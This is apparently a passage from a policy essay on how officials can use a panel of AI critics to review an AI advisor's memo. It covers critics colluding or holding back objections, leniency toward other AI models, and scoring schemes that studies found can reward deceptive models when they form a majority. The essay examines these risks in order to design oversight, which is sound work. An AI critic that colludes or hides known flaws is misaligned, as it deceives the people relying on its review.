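Idowu and colleagues sort human rules against cartels and corruption into five groups: penalties, rewards for informers, monitoring, market design, and governance. Penalties don't carry over well to a panel of AI critics. In one simulation they cite, a penalty on high prices almost eliminated collusion between simple pricing programs, but those programs were learning from the penalty. The officials rent their critics and cannot train them. They can stop using a model, but its developer may soon release a slightly different version under a new name.

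Separating the critics is the easiest measure to adopt. Competition authorities often recommend sealed bids over open auctions because members of a cartel can see cheating in an open auction and retaliate at once, whereas in a sealed auction a member can undercut the others before they find out. Independent written reviews similarly let a critic break an agreement before the other critics can respond. The officials also do not need to tell a critic which other models are on the panel, or how many there are.

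The people involved should be kept separate too. Idowu and colleagues recommend that those who build or operate a system should not control its oversight. The advisor's developer and the official who wants the limit adopted should therefore have no part in choosing the critics or writing their instructions. Buying all three critics through one service weakens this separation, because one company may then add its own instructions to every model. Some public projects employ an outside observer to watch the evaluation of bids and make sure nobody makes a side deal. An official from another department could do this for the panel.

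Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a different, partly overlapping view of the situation, so that agents cannot easily tell whether the others are keeping to an agreement. That would probably separate the critics too much for this panel, because a critic that sees only part of the list is more likely to miss a gap between claims than to collude.

Rewards for exposing a flaw work by making members of a cartel distrust one another. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, but MAN received full immunity from a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar reward for AI systems, giving a bounty to an agent that reports another's misconduct if an overseer verifies the report.

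Officials could apply this to omissions. After the first three reviews, they could give all of them to a fresh critic and ask for the most serious objection that none of them contains. They could pay that critic's supplier a bonus for each omission an official confirms. In the earlier calculation, this lowers q, because it is less certain that every other critic will stay silent, and raises r for the critic that reports.

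Bounties have drawbacks, however. They encourage false reports, which somebody has to check, and Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might learn to take turns colluding and reporting to collect the bounties. On an unresolved question, officials can confirm only some kinds of flaw. They can verify that the draft limits single training runs and not their total, but they can't verify that a critic was wrong about a rival leader's intentions. A bonus for confirmed flaws would therefore draw critics towards the parts of the memo that are easiest to check, which they already tend to favour. The officials could reduce this effect by paying only for flaws that would change the recommendation.

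Rotation makes partners less predictable. Regulators move staff between posts so that nobody gets too close to the firms they supervise, and new competitors can have a similar effect on a market. Until 2012, the three established mobile operators in France avoided offering cheap plans that would take customers from their expensive ones. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered, all three launched low-cost brands. Idowu and colleagues cite this case and a 2025 study by Keppo and others, in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among LLMs.

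The officials could keep a list of five or six approved critics and draw three at random for each memo. This does little good if all the critics learned the same leniency in training. Rotation also means each critic builds up a record more slowly, so the officials should rotate within a tested group and not bring in unknown models just for variety.

Hiding who wrote the memo is aimed at critics' disposition to go easy on other models, which the other measures mostly don't address. The officials can remove the advisor's name, its developer's name and any mention that an AI model wrote the memo. Cassel and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to work, because Claude responded to the label on the other agent but not detectably to the model behind it. But a critic that reads several pages of the advisor's prose may recognise the style. Rewriting the memo as a list of claims removes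 some of that style.

The officials can also check whether a memo's named author affects a particular critic's judgement. They give the critic the same memo in several fresh sessions, naming its own model family as the author in half and a rival developer in the other half, and compare the number of serious objections. A large difference would be a good reason to replace the critic. If there is no difference, the critic may still be equally lenient towards all AI models, so the officials should include some sessions that attribute the memo to a human civil servant.

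## Testing and scoring critics when the real question gives no answer

The officials cannot score the critics on the two-year limit itself, because nobody has a list of its real flaws. They can test the critics on flaws they planted themselves or on questions already settled, and they can compare the critics' reports with one another. Tests with known flaws give the clearest results. Scores based only on comparing the reports are much weaker evidence, and some can reward a shared mistake.

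### Planting errors in policy memos

A test with seeded errors could run as follows:

1. Take twenty memos on past decisions that specialists have already checked and corrected.
2. Make two copies of each, and plant one serious flaw in one of them.
3. Vary the flaws. Some memos might misquote a treaty or state a forecast too confidently. Others might leave out an assumption, change the meaning of a term halfway through or never consider an obvious alternative.
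4. Give every copy to each critic in a fresh session, with the instructions it will get for the real memo.
5. Count a catch only if the critic identifies the planted flaw and explains why it matters. Count a false alarm if it raises a serious objection to a clean copy and a specialist finds the objection wrong.

The officials need both counts. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports how often models rejected flawed cases in mechanics, and how often they wrongly flagged valid ones:

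| Model and task | Flawed cases rejected | Valid cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna, first task | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, first task | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-6-Luna, second task | 10 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Haiku 5.5, second task | 12 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Haiku 5.5, second task, different prompt | 18 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

GPT-6-Luna has an excellent catch rate on the first task, but it also flags many sound claims. If 20 of the 100 claims in a set of memos were flawed, at these rates it would flag 19 of the flawed claims and 60 of the sound ones, so only 24% of its objections would be right. Gemini 4 Argon would flag 3 flawed claims and probably few sound ones, although 0 false alarms out of 20 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 16%. Neither would be much use alone. The table also shows that a different task or prompt can change both rates a lot, so the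 officials should score each kind of flaw separately and keep the instructions fixed.

They should also record which flaws each critic missed. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) describes a software testing experiment in which 30 people, with help from an LLM, looked for 38 known defects. They found 6.5 each on average and 33 between them. The group would probably have missed none, rather than five, if every defect had been equally easy to find and people had missed them independently.

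The main weakness of seeded errors is that testers can plant only flaws they can think of. Suppose a critic catches 80% of the planted flaws, and those kinds of flaw make up 60% of the serious flaws in real memos. Its true catch rate could be anywhere from 48%, if it catches none of the other kinds, to 88%, if it catches them all. The loophole in the two-year limit might be one of the kinds nobody thought to plant. Flaws in AI advice are especially likely to be missed this way because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, AI systems may make mistakes that do not resemble human ones.

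Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI model hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them. The officials could do the same with memos, so that the people who judge the test don't choose the flaws. The model that hides the errors should come from a different model family than any of the critics, since a critic might find its own family's errors unusually easy or hard to spot. The officials can also reuse real mistakes that reviewers overlooked for years. Whoever plants a flaw should rewrite the surrounding text to match, or a critic may catch the flaw by noticing that two paragraphs contradict each other, without understanding what is wrong with the policy.

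### Questions that somebody has already settled

A proxy question requires the critic to judge a whole case, which is closer to the real task than finding one planted flaw. Bowkis and colleagues propose drawing such questions either from research whose results came out after the model's training cutoff, so it cannot have read them, or from work that a specialist can judge but an ordinary user cannot.

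For the first kind, the officials could proceed like this:

1. Find the date on which each critic's training data ends. Collect negotiations, trials and policy decisions whose results appeared after the latest of these dates.
2. Reconstruct the advice as it stood before the result, and turn off the critics' web search.
3. Ask each critic which claim in the advice is most likely to fail, and why.
4. Compare its answer with what happened.

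Suppose that in 35 of 50 cases, or 70%, a critic correctly picks the claim that failed. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%, so a rival that was right in 30 cases could easily be as good. Fifty cases may be hard to find, because developers keep releasing models with more recent training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest making more cases available by using weaker models with earlier training cutoffs. That helps researchers who study how skills carry over, but the officials want to know about the models they will use.

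For the second kind, two retired weapons inspectors could separately grade 60 objections to a memo about inspections. If they agree on 48, the officials can score the critics on those. But the test has to leave out the other 12, and objections on which specialists disagree are probably the most similar to those about the two-year limit. The inspectors may also agree on something false.

Famous cases make poor proxies, even if somebody changes the names. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used the Wason selection task, a well-known puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. On the classic version, models in reasoning mode mostly agreed even when they could not see one another's answers, which fits the idea that they remembered the solution. On a disguised version with the same logic, they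 still agreed but mostly on wrong answers. A critic that explains well what was wrong with the British probation contracts may likewise be repeating the published inquiries.

Carlsmith's generalisation problem remains even with fresh cases, because nobody can score the critics on the unresolved question to see whether their skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI model to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the model has learned to predict the wrong thing, even though the two tasks look similar.

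The officials can partly check whether scores on answerable questions carry over to the two-year limit by ranking the critics on facts, then on three-month forecasts, then on questions that specialists have graded. If the same critics come first each time, it is more plausible that they would also come first on the next, harder kind of question. If the order changes at every step, the scores are little guide to how well the critics would do on the two-year limit. Skill at finding a misread document or a gap in an argument probably does carry over, because the critic does the same work whether or not the question ever resolves. There is much less reason to expect skill at forecasting to carry over to a policy that nobody has tried.

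### Estimating missed flaws from overlap

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), software engineers have used this method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection. It can be applied to the critics' reports on the real memo, with no answer key:

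estimated total = (flaws the first critic found × flaws the second found) ÷ flaws both found

Suppose one critic finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 found by both. The second critic found half of the flaws that the first one found, so its 10 are presumably about half of all the flaws, and the total should be about 20. Together the critics found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16, which leaves about four undiscovered.

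The officials should use the reviews each critic wrote before any discussion, merge objections that make the same point, and have someone confirm that each flaw is real. False objections are less likely to overlap, so they inflate the estimate of the total number of flaws, and they can be common. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), AI reviewers proposed about 171 security flaws in software, and adversarial review rejected about 135 of them. If three of the first critic's 12 flaws and two of the second's 10 turn out to be false, and all six shared ones are real, the estimate falls from 20 to 9 × 8 ÷ 6, or 12. The critics would have found 11 of those.

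Correlated errors push the estimate in the other direction, making it too low, which is more dangerous. Suppose the memo has 30 flaws, ten of them in a blind spot the critics share. Among the other 20, the critics find 12 and 10, with 6 in common, as before. The formula still gives 20, and no one could detect the ten in the blind spot from the critics' reports.

The estimate can be too low even if every flaw has some chance of discovery. Suppose that ten of the 30 flaws are easy and 20 are hard:

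| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | finds 90% | finds 15% | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Second critic | finds 80% | finds 10% | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Both critics | 72% | 1.5% | 7.2 + 0.3 = 7.5 |

The estimate is now 12 × 10 ÷ 7.5, or 16. The critics have found an average of 14.5 flaws between them, so the officials would expect one or two more, when about fifteen remain. The estimate is too low because both critics find the easy flaws, which increases their overlap, and the formula gives a lower total when the overlap is larger.

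Software inspectors have the same problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam explain in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that real inspections do not fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so it underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. A panel of three critics is therefore too small, and the example with two critics only illustrates the arithmetic.

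*A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a version called the jackknife, which allows some flaws to be harder to find than others:

estimated total = flaws found + flaws only one critic found × (critics − 1) ÷ critics

If four critics find 20 flaws between them, and nine of those flaws were each found by only one critic, the estimated total is 20 + 9 × 3/4, or about 27. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a related formula to estimate how many useful changes to a prompt researchers have not yet discovered. The paper treats the result as a lower bound, and the officials should do the same, because no formula of this type can count flaws that every critic is certain to miss.

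If the estimate usually came to two thirds of the true number on memos with seeded errors, the officials could correct it by multiplying by 1.5. Wohlin and colleagues found that a correction based on experience improved their estimates, but *A Comprehensive Evaluation* found limits to calibrating on earlier inspections, both in theory and in its data. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking for flaws, but the officials shouldn't stop because of a low one. They should also avoid the method when they have told the critics to attack from opposite sides, because those instructions reduce the overlap in the flaws the critics find and make the estimate too high.

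### Using agreement as a score

Another approach is to score each critic by comparing its report with those of other critics. A developer can use this score as a reward in training. The officials only rent their critics, so the score would mainly help them decide which ones to keep.

The simplest rule, output agreement, rewards a critic for giving the same answer as another critic. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) illustrates the problem with someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but doubts that others will. That person scores better by answering just "lynx". Similarly, the only critic to notice a loophole would score better by leaving it out. Critics would also all get full marks if they all reported "no flaw".

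When answers can be checked, agreement between models is some evidence that an answer is right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes tests where several models chose among twelve answers written by another model. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the answer favoured by agreement across models was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the answer that the original model gave most often. But the method could not correct errors that the models shared.

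Those errors matter most on hard questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when eight AI answers to the same medical question all matched, the shared answer was wrong 13.4% of the time on one standard test and 79% of the time on a much harder one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges gave only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Errors were even more closely linked among the accurate frontier models tested, including models from different providers.

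The officials can test a unanimous verdict by showing the critics evidence against it. In *Unanimously Wrong*, retrieved counter-evidence overturned between 14.0% and 26.5% of wrong verdicts on three tests, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 verdicts. So a verdict that changes deserves suspicion, although most of the wrong verdicts did not change.

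### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards a report for helping somebody to predict other reports, which is not the same as matching them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely critic B's report is, then reads critic A's report and estimates again:

A's score = ln(probability of B's report after reading A's) − ln(probability before)

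Suppose the expert gives a 15% chance that B will report the loophole. After reading A's explanation of how a state could split a training run, it raises this to 45%. A scores ln(0.45 ÷ 0.15), or 1.10. This rewards informative reviews, because describing the memo's real problems should help the expert predict what other careful readers will find. In theory, if everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium (no critic gains by being the only one to change its strategy), and no other equilibrium gives critics a higher expected score.

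A panel that always reports "no flaw" scores zero if the expert already expects it to. But suppose the expert gives a 60% chance that B will find nothing, and raises it to 80% after reading A's clean review. A then scores ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6), or 0.29, for a review with no useful content.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on questions with known answers. They trained a model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer prediction scores and recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction also distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones when they came from models more than 100 times the expert's size. Asking a model to grade the answers directly was worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the grader's size.

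The results by subject are less encouraging for policy advice. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. A critic's good score on technical questions is therefore little reason to trust a similar score on questions about the intentions of rival states.

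### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each critic for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted:

information score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

If 30% of critics report a flaw and the average prediction, taken as a geometric mean, was 15%, each critic that reported it scores ln 2, or 0.69. Those that reported no flaw score ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85), or −0.19. Seeing a flaw should make a critic expect more of the others to have seen it too, so a real flaw should turn up more often than the whole group predicted.

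A second part, the prediction score, penalises inaccurate predictions. A critic that predicted 15% when the true share was 30% loses 0.07. The two parts add up to about 0.62 for each critic that reported the flaw and −0.27 for each of the others.

When the two parts of the score have equal weight, the critics' scores add up to zero. Critics that all report "no flaw", and predict that everyone will, also score zero each, so honest reporting doesn't raise the group's total. The officials can improve this by giving the prediction score half weight. In the example, honest critics would then score 0.036 on average, while critics that all report and predict "no flaw" would still score zero.

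A panel of three can instead reward a critic for inventing a flaw. Suppose all three critics predict that only 1% will report a flaw, and one of them invents a flaw. That critic makes up a third of the panel, so its information score is ln(0.333 ÷ 0.01), or 3.5, while its prediction penalty is only 0.9. Prelec's guarantee is for large groups, and asking the same critic a hundred times would not produce independent answers.

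Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, do use many answers from one model, but their aim is to stop it from changing its answers to please the user. Training with the truth serum as the reward cut the rate of such changes from 23% to 4% on true-or-false questions, and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. They also prove that, in their theoretical model, a group that agrees in advance on a common answering rule cannot get a higher information score than an honest group. The method is useful for developers, but it rewards the model for reporting what it learned from its training data. If that data taught it something false about inspections, it would learn to state the error more firmly.

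### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, people are paid according to what eventually happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the final participant's prediction. It would work as follows for the question of whether states can get around the two-year limit:

1. The critics arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier predictions and gives its own probability.
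2. After each prediction, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. The last few critics receive a flat fee.
4. Each earlier critic is paid for how much closer it moved the market to the final prediction.

Suppose the market stands at 50%, a critic moves it to 70%, and the final prediction is 80%. The critic earns 0.8 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5), or 0.17. If it had moved the market to 30%, it would have lost 0.34. The final critic has more information than any critic before it, so its prediction is a reasonable substitute for the truth, and an early critic does best by reporting honestly. The flat fee removes late critics' incentive to influence a final prediction that is only a step or two away.

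If every critic repeats the same low probability, nobody improves on the previous prediction, so everyone earns zero, which is less than honest critics would earn. This is still an equilibrium, because a critic that reports a different probability loses money if the final critic sticks with the low one.

The proof assumes that, once the truth is fixed, each critic's information is independent of the others', which is not the case for critics that learned from the same literature. If they all wrongly treat large training runs as hard to split, each new prediction will seem to confirm the last, and the market will settle on the wrong answer with high confidence. The market also needs many more than three participants. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that an organiser could put trusted participants at the end, so the officials could use human specialists there. The 2023 paper calls for experiments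 but reports none.

### How these scores can make evaluation worse

Scores based on other critics' reports can do harm. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction punished deceptive participants when they were a minority but rewarded them when they made up half the group or more. The method resisted deception better with a much smaller expert. If two of three critics shared a reason to hide the loophole, the score might lead the officials to drop the honest one.

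Critics could also coordinate without meaning to deceive. They might, for example, all object to memos with few citations. Their reports would take almost no work and would predict one another very well, but would not show whether the policy was sound. Gao and others argued in 2016 that peer prediction "makes things worse", and Srinivasan and colleagues cite them on how serious uninformative agreement can be.

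Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding honest reports without checking them, and concluded that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them in policy. One reason is that people rarely understand how their reports affect their rewards. That may matter less for AI models. A more important problem is that most of these mechanisms rely on respondents caring only about the reward and not about the decision, and a critic may have a stake in whether the limit goes ahead.

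Random checks are a better use of the officials' effort. Lehmann notes that a reward tied to the truth still encourages honesty when there is only some chance that anybody will check the report. The officials could investigate one in five of the checkable objections, chosen at random after the reviews arrive, and judge the critics on those. This gives critics no reason to agree with one another, but it can't test claims that nobody can check.

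### Asking what a later evaluator will say

Another proposal turns an unresolved question into a forecast. The officials would save the memo and the reviews, and promise to have the most trusted AI evaluator available in ten years score the advice from 0 to 100. Human or AI forecasters would predict that score now and be paid once the advice is scored. Instead of setting a date, the officials could wait until an evaluator meets a standard they agree on in advance.

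The later evaluator would probably reason better than today's models, and it could check whether the rivals had signed. But it could not observe what would have happened under licensing at home, so part of its score would still be a judgement. The forecasters would also be predicting the evaluator's opinion, which matches the truth only if the evaluator is right.

The later evaluator may well share today's errors, since its developers will probably train it on much of the same literature, and perhaps on today's memos and the reviews that missed the loophole. If it repeats a mistake, the scheme rewards forecasters who predicted the mistake and penalises those who predicted the correct verdict. Several evaluators from different developers would help only to the extent that their errors differ. Human specialists could also score the advice, and forecasters would then have to predict both scores.

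Advice about catastrophes has a further problem, which Lehmann describes for forecasts of global risks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the limit fails and a catastrophe follows. The evaluator would score the advice 80 if there were no catastrophe and 10 if there were one, so the expected score is 73. But forecasters who expect no payment after a catastrophe will ignore that case and predict 80. Paying them sooner, for predicting what a panel of specialists will say next year, avoids this problem but brings back the errors of present-day judges.

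## Deciding how far to rely on advice that survived criticism

Suppose the officials have considered every objection to the two-year limit and still think the advice is right. On the invented figures below, the chance that the advice is unsound then falls from 40% to between 15% and 19%. Officials who wrongly assumed that the critics make independent mistakes would tell ministers that the chance was 5%.

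### What survival is worth

Every input here is invented. Before the review, the officials put the chance that the advice is unsound at 40%, meaning that it contains a serious flaw. Sound advice survives three critics 80% of the time, and a mistaken objection defeats it the other 20%. Bayes' rule then gives:

chance that surviving advice is unsound = (unsound and survives) ÷ (unsound and survives + sound and survives)

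1. The chance that the advice is sound and survives is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48.
2. If the critics miss flaws independently, unsound advice survives with probability 0.064. The chance that the advice is unsound and survives is 0.4 × 0.064, or 0.0256, and 0.0256 ÷ (0.0256 + 0.48) is about 5%.
3. With the shared blind spot, unsound advice survives with probability 0.2125. The result is 0.085 ÷ (0.085 + 0.48), or about 15%.
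4. Now add a 10% chance that all three critics hold back, so that any advice survives. Unsound advice survives with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2125, or 0.291, and sound advice with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.82. The result is 0.1165 ÷ (0.1165 + 0.492), or about 19%.

To see which input matters most, the officials can start from the last step and change one at a time:

| Input | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
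|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the advice was unsound before the review | 20% | 8% | 60% | 35% |
| Share of flaws in the blind spot, if one critic still misses 40% of all flaws | 0% | 11% | 40% | 27% |
| Chance that all the critics hold back | 0% | 15% | 30% | 26% |
| Chance that sound advice survives honest critics | 60% | 23% | 95% | 17% |

Over these ranges, the starting probability matters most, and the panel cannot supply it. The officials could base it on how many of the advisor's earlier memos specialists found seriously flawed. The blind spot matters second most, and seeded errors give at least a rough estimate of it. Adding critics hardly matters by this stage, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the 19% to 18.5%, assuming they defeated no more of the sound advice than three do.

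Ministers may not share the officials' starting probability, so it helps to report separately that survival divides the odds of unsoundness by about 2.8 (0.82 ÷ 0.291). A minister who began at even odds should end with about a 26% probability that the advice is unsound.

### Why unanimity is weak evidence

When all three critics clear the memo, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because something may have led them to clear it whatever it contained. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this problem for police identity parades. They assume even odds of guilt, witness error rates taken from experiments, and a 1% chance that the police run the parade so badly that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. On these assumptions, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls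 to about 59% with ten. Real witnesses make so many mistakes that ten in agreement suggest a biased parade. The paper notes that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom every judge had condemned.

The same reasoning applies when critics are told to attack a memo and none of them raises a serious objection. Suppose an honest critic finds nothing serious to say about 30% of sound memos. Three independent honest critics would all find nothing only 2.7% of the time. If the chance that all three would hold back was 10% beforehand, it rises to about 80% once none of them objects. That 80% would be lower if some memos are so good that every honest critic clears them. Even so, a memo that has survived several strong objections may deserve more confidence than one that drew none.

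Unanimity is also weak evidence if the critics are honest but alike. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time on average, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models, and adding five of these to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of the three frontier models was right slightly more often than a vote of the mixed group. The officials may therefore want to read a weaker model's objections without counting its vote.

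Voting can also reject a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority of the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4%, so a correct answer lost the vote on about one question in seven. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

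People still find AI agreement persuasive. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that a majority of AI agents changed people's opinions fastest and furthest on factual questions, while the effects on questions of value were smaller and less consistent. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that one dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform but did not necessarily improve decisions. On two of that study's three tasks, relying on a unanimous panel made people more accurate. The officials should write down their own verdicts before they learn how many critics agree.

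Goldhaber is more hopeful about agreement. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, he argues that AI advisors with reliable, shared methods would identify the same real dangers, and that governments could coordinate because each would know the others were hearing similar advice. But he assumes that the advisors' answers are good, and concedes that they may be too hard to validate.

### Reading a disagreement that lasts

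If the critics still disagree after the exchange, the officials should find out where the disagreement starts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sorts the premises of an argument into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. It also separates root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root were resolved. The paper uses several LLMs to help apply this method to arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. That is one root of their disagreement, and four of their other disputes follow from it.

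| Root | Example from the two-year limit | What more criticism can do | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Does the draft limit total computation? | Very little once somebody has read the draft | A source |
| Forecast | Will two rivals sign within a year? | Expose vague wording or a neglected precedent | Time |
| Causal assumption | Are rivals racing because they fear falling behind? | Find a missing step, a rival explanation or a possible test | Research or a trial |
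| Value | How much national lead is a lower risk worth? | Expose a hidden or inconsistent weight | A decision by ministers |

More criticism probably helps most with causal assumptions, because a critic can suggest a mechanism nobody had considered. A dispute about definitions, such as what counts as a training run, should end once both sides use the same wording.

In the podcast arguments about existential risk, causal beliefs made up about 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, facts 19% and values 11%. Values may be easy to miss, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated but only about 9% of their factual ones. The models filled in the unstated premises, which involves some guesswork. Officials can ask each critic whether it would change its recommendation if the other side were right about the disputed claim. If it would not, the disagreement probably has another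 root.

Further argument may not move either side much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Academics who collaborate with their opponents report somewhat more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

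AI critics may concede more easily than these people did, but earlier experiments show that models often concede without a good reason. Once the officials have found the root of the disagreement and nobody has anything new to say about it, they should report the disagreement to ministers as unresolved.

### Acting while doubt remains

If there is a 19% chance that the advice is unsound, following it is worthwhile on average only if the harm from unsound advice is less than about four times the benefit from sound advice (0.81 ÷ 0.19). At 5%, the limit rises to nineteen times. The officials can reduce either the possible harm or the doubt.

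Reversible steps reduce the harm if the advice is wrong. The government could offer a six-month limit that lapses unless the parties renew it. Waiting is not always reversible, though, because a rival might complete a very large training run while ministers are still deciding.

The officials should also set dates for testing the checkable claims and agree now what each result would change. For instance, the government might withdraw the offer if no rival has signed after a year. The officials should not expect these tests to settle much of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups closer together, and one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap.

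Human analysts are most useful where all the models learned from similar material. A specialist who caught half of the flaws that got past the panel, and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound advice, would reduce the share of surviving advice that is flawed from 19% to about 12%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that human reviewers share biases too. An engineer who has split training runs between sites is therefore likely to add more than another scholar of missile treaties. The analysts should read the memo before they read the critics' reviews.

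The officials can also look for an option that does tolerably well whichever critic is right. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, developed a method based on this idea, called robust decision making. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain the method in *Tough enough?* using Robalino and Lempert's study of climate policy. The analysts compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of plausible assumptions. For each set, they calculated every policy's regret, or how far it fell short of the best policy under those assumptions. They then looked for policies with low regret throughout, and for the conditions under which each would fail.

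With only a few assumptions to compare, the officials can do this by hand. In this table, ministers have given each option an invented score out of 100:

| Option | The advisor is right | Rivals split their runs | The danger is small | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year limit | 90 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Licensing at home | 60 | 60 | 55 | 30 |
| Six-month renewable limit plus licensing | 75 | 55 | 60 | 20 |
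| No new rules | 20 | 20 | 80 | 70 |

The renewable limit never scores highest, but it is always within 20 points of the option that does. Ministers should do the scoring, because each score includes a judgement about what matters.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two objections to using robustness as a rule. First, the rule is meant for people who cannot assign probabilities, yet a measure of how widely an option succeeds looks like a probability itself. Saying that an option does well in "two cases out of three" in effect gives the cases equal weight. Second, it is unclear why an option that is good enough everywhere should be acceptable if another is more robust. If 50 points is good enough, both licensing and the renewable limit pass, and the rule does not choose between them. Mogensen and Thorstad think the first objection may be answerable, and they defend settling for "good enough" by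 comparing it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

The table contains only the cases somebody thought of, which is a more practical problem for the officials. Robust decision making therefore ends with a search for cases where the chosen option fails. A critic that has not seen the table could do this search.

### Whether a panel can replace trust

Doubt remains partly because the critics may hold back. Drexler thinks good design can deal with this without requiring trust in any one model. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he describes an arrangement in which competing systems propose and criticise plans, people choose between the plans, and separate systems carry out and monitor the work. He adds that guaranteeing one model's good behaviour would not make AI safe, since people could still use AI incompetently or maliciously.

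The opposing view is that the officials must be able to trust at least one critic to look for flaws. They can often check an objection without trusting the critic that raised it, but when no critic objects, they have nothing to check. The calculation partly supports this view. Even if honest critics caught every flaw, a 10% chance that all three hold back would leave a 7.5% chance that surviving advice is unsound. To get that below 1%, the officials would have to reduce the chance that all three hold back to about 1.2%.

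The main question is whether the critics would hold back for separate reasons. If so, all three will rarely do it together. If they share a cause, such as a trained reluctance to criticise other models, all three may hold back whenever one does. The varied roles and histories that Drexler proposes are meant to keep the causes separate. With current models, officials don't have to trust the panel on the objections it raises, as long as somebody can check them. To rely on the absence of other objections, they still need evidence that the critics tried to find them. They could add a flaw to the real memo, of a kind the critics usually catch, and correct it before the memo goes to ministers. If all three miss it, the officials have good reason to doubt the rest of their reviews. A human specialist whom the officials trust could also serve as a critic who is sure to try.

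### What the written record should contain

An outsider cannot judge the exercise from a statement that three AI models reviewed the advice. Koçak and colleagues provide a useful model for a fuller record. They published the versions of their models, the exact prompts and the rates at which the models agreed, and had two people check 200 of the extracted arguments. The officials' record should contain:

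- the original memo, the list of claims and any later changes to either;
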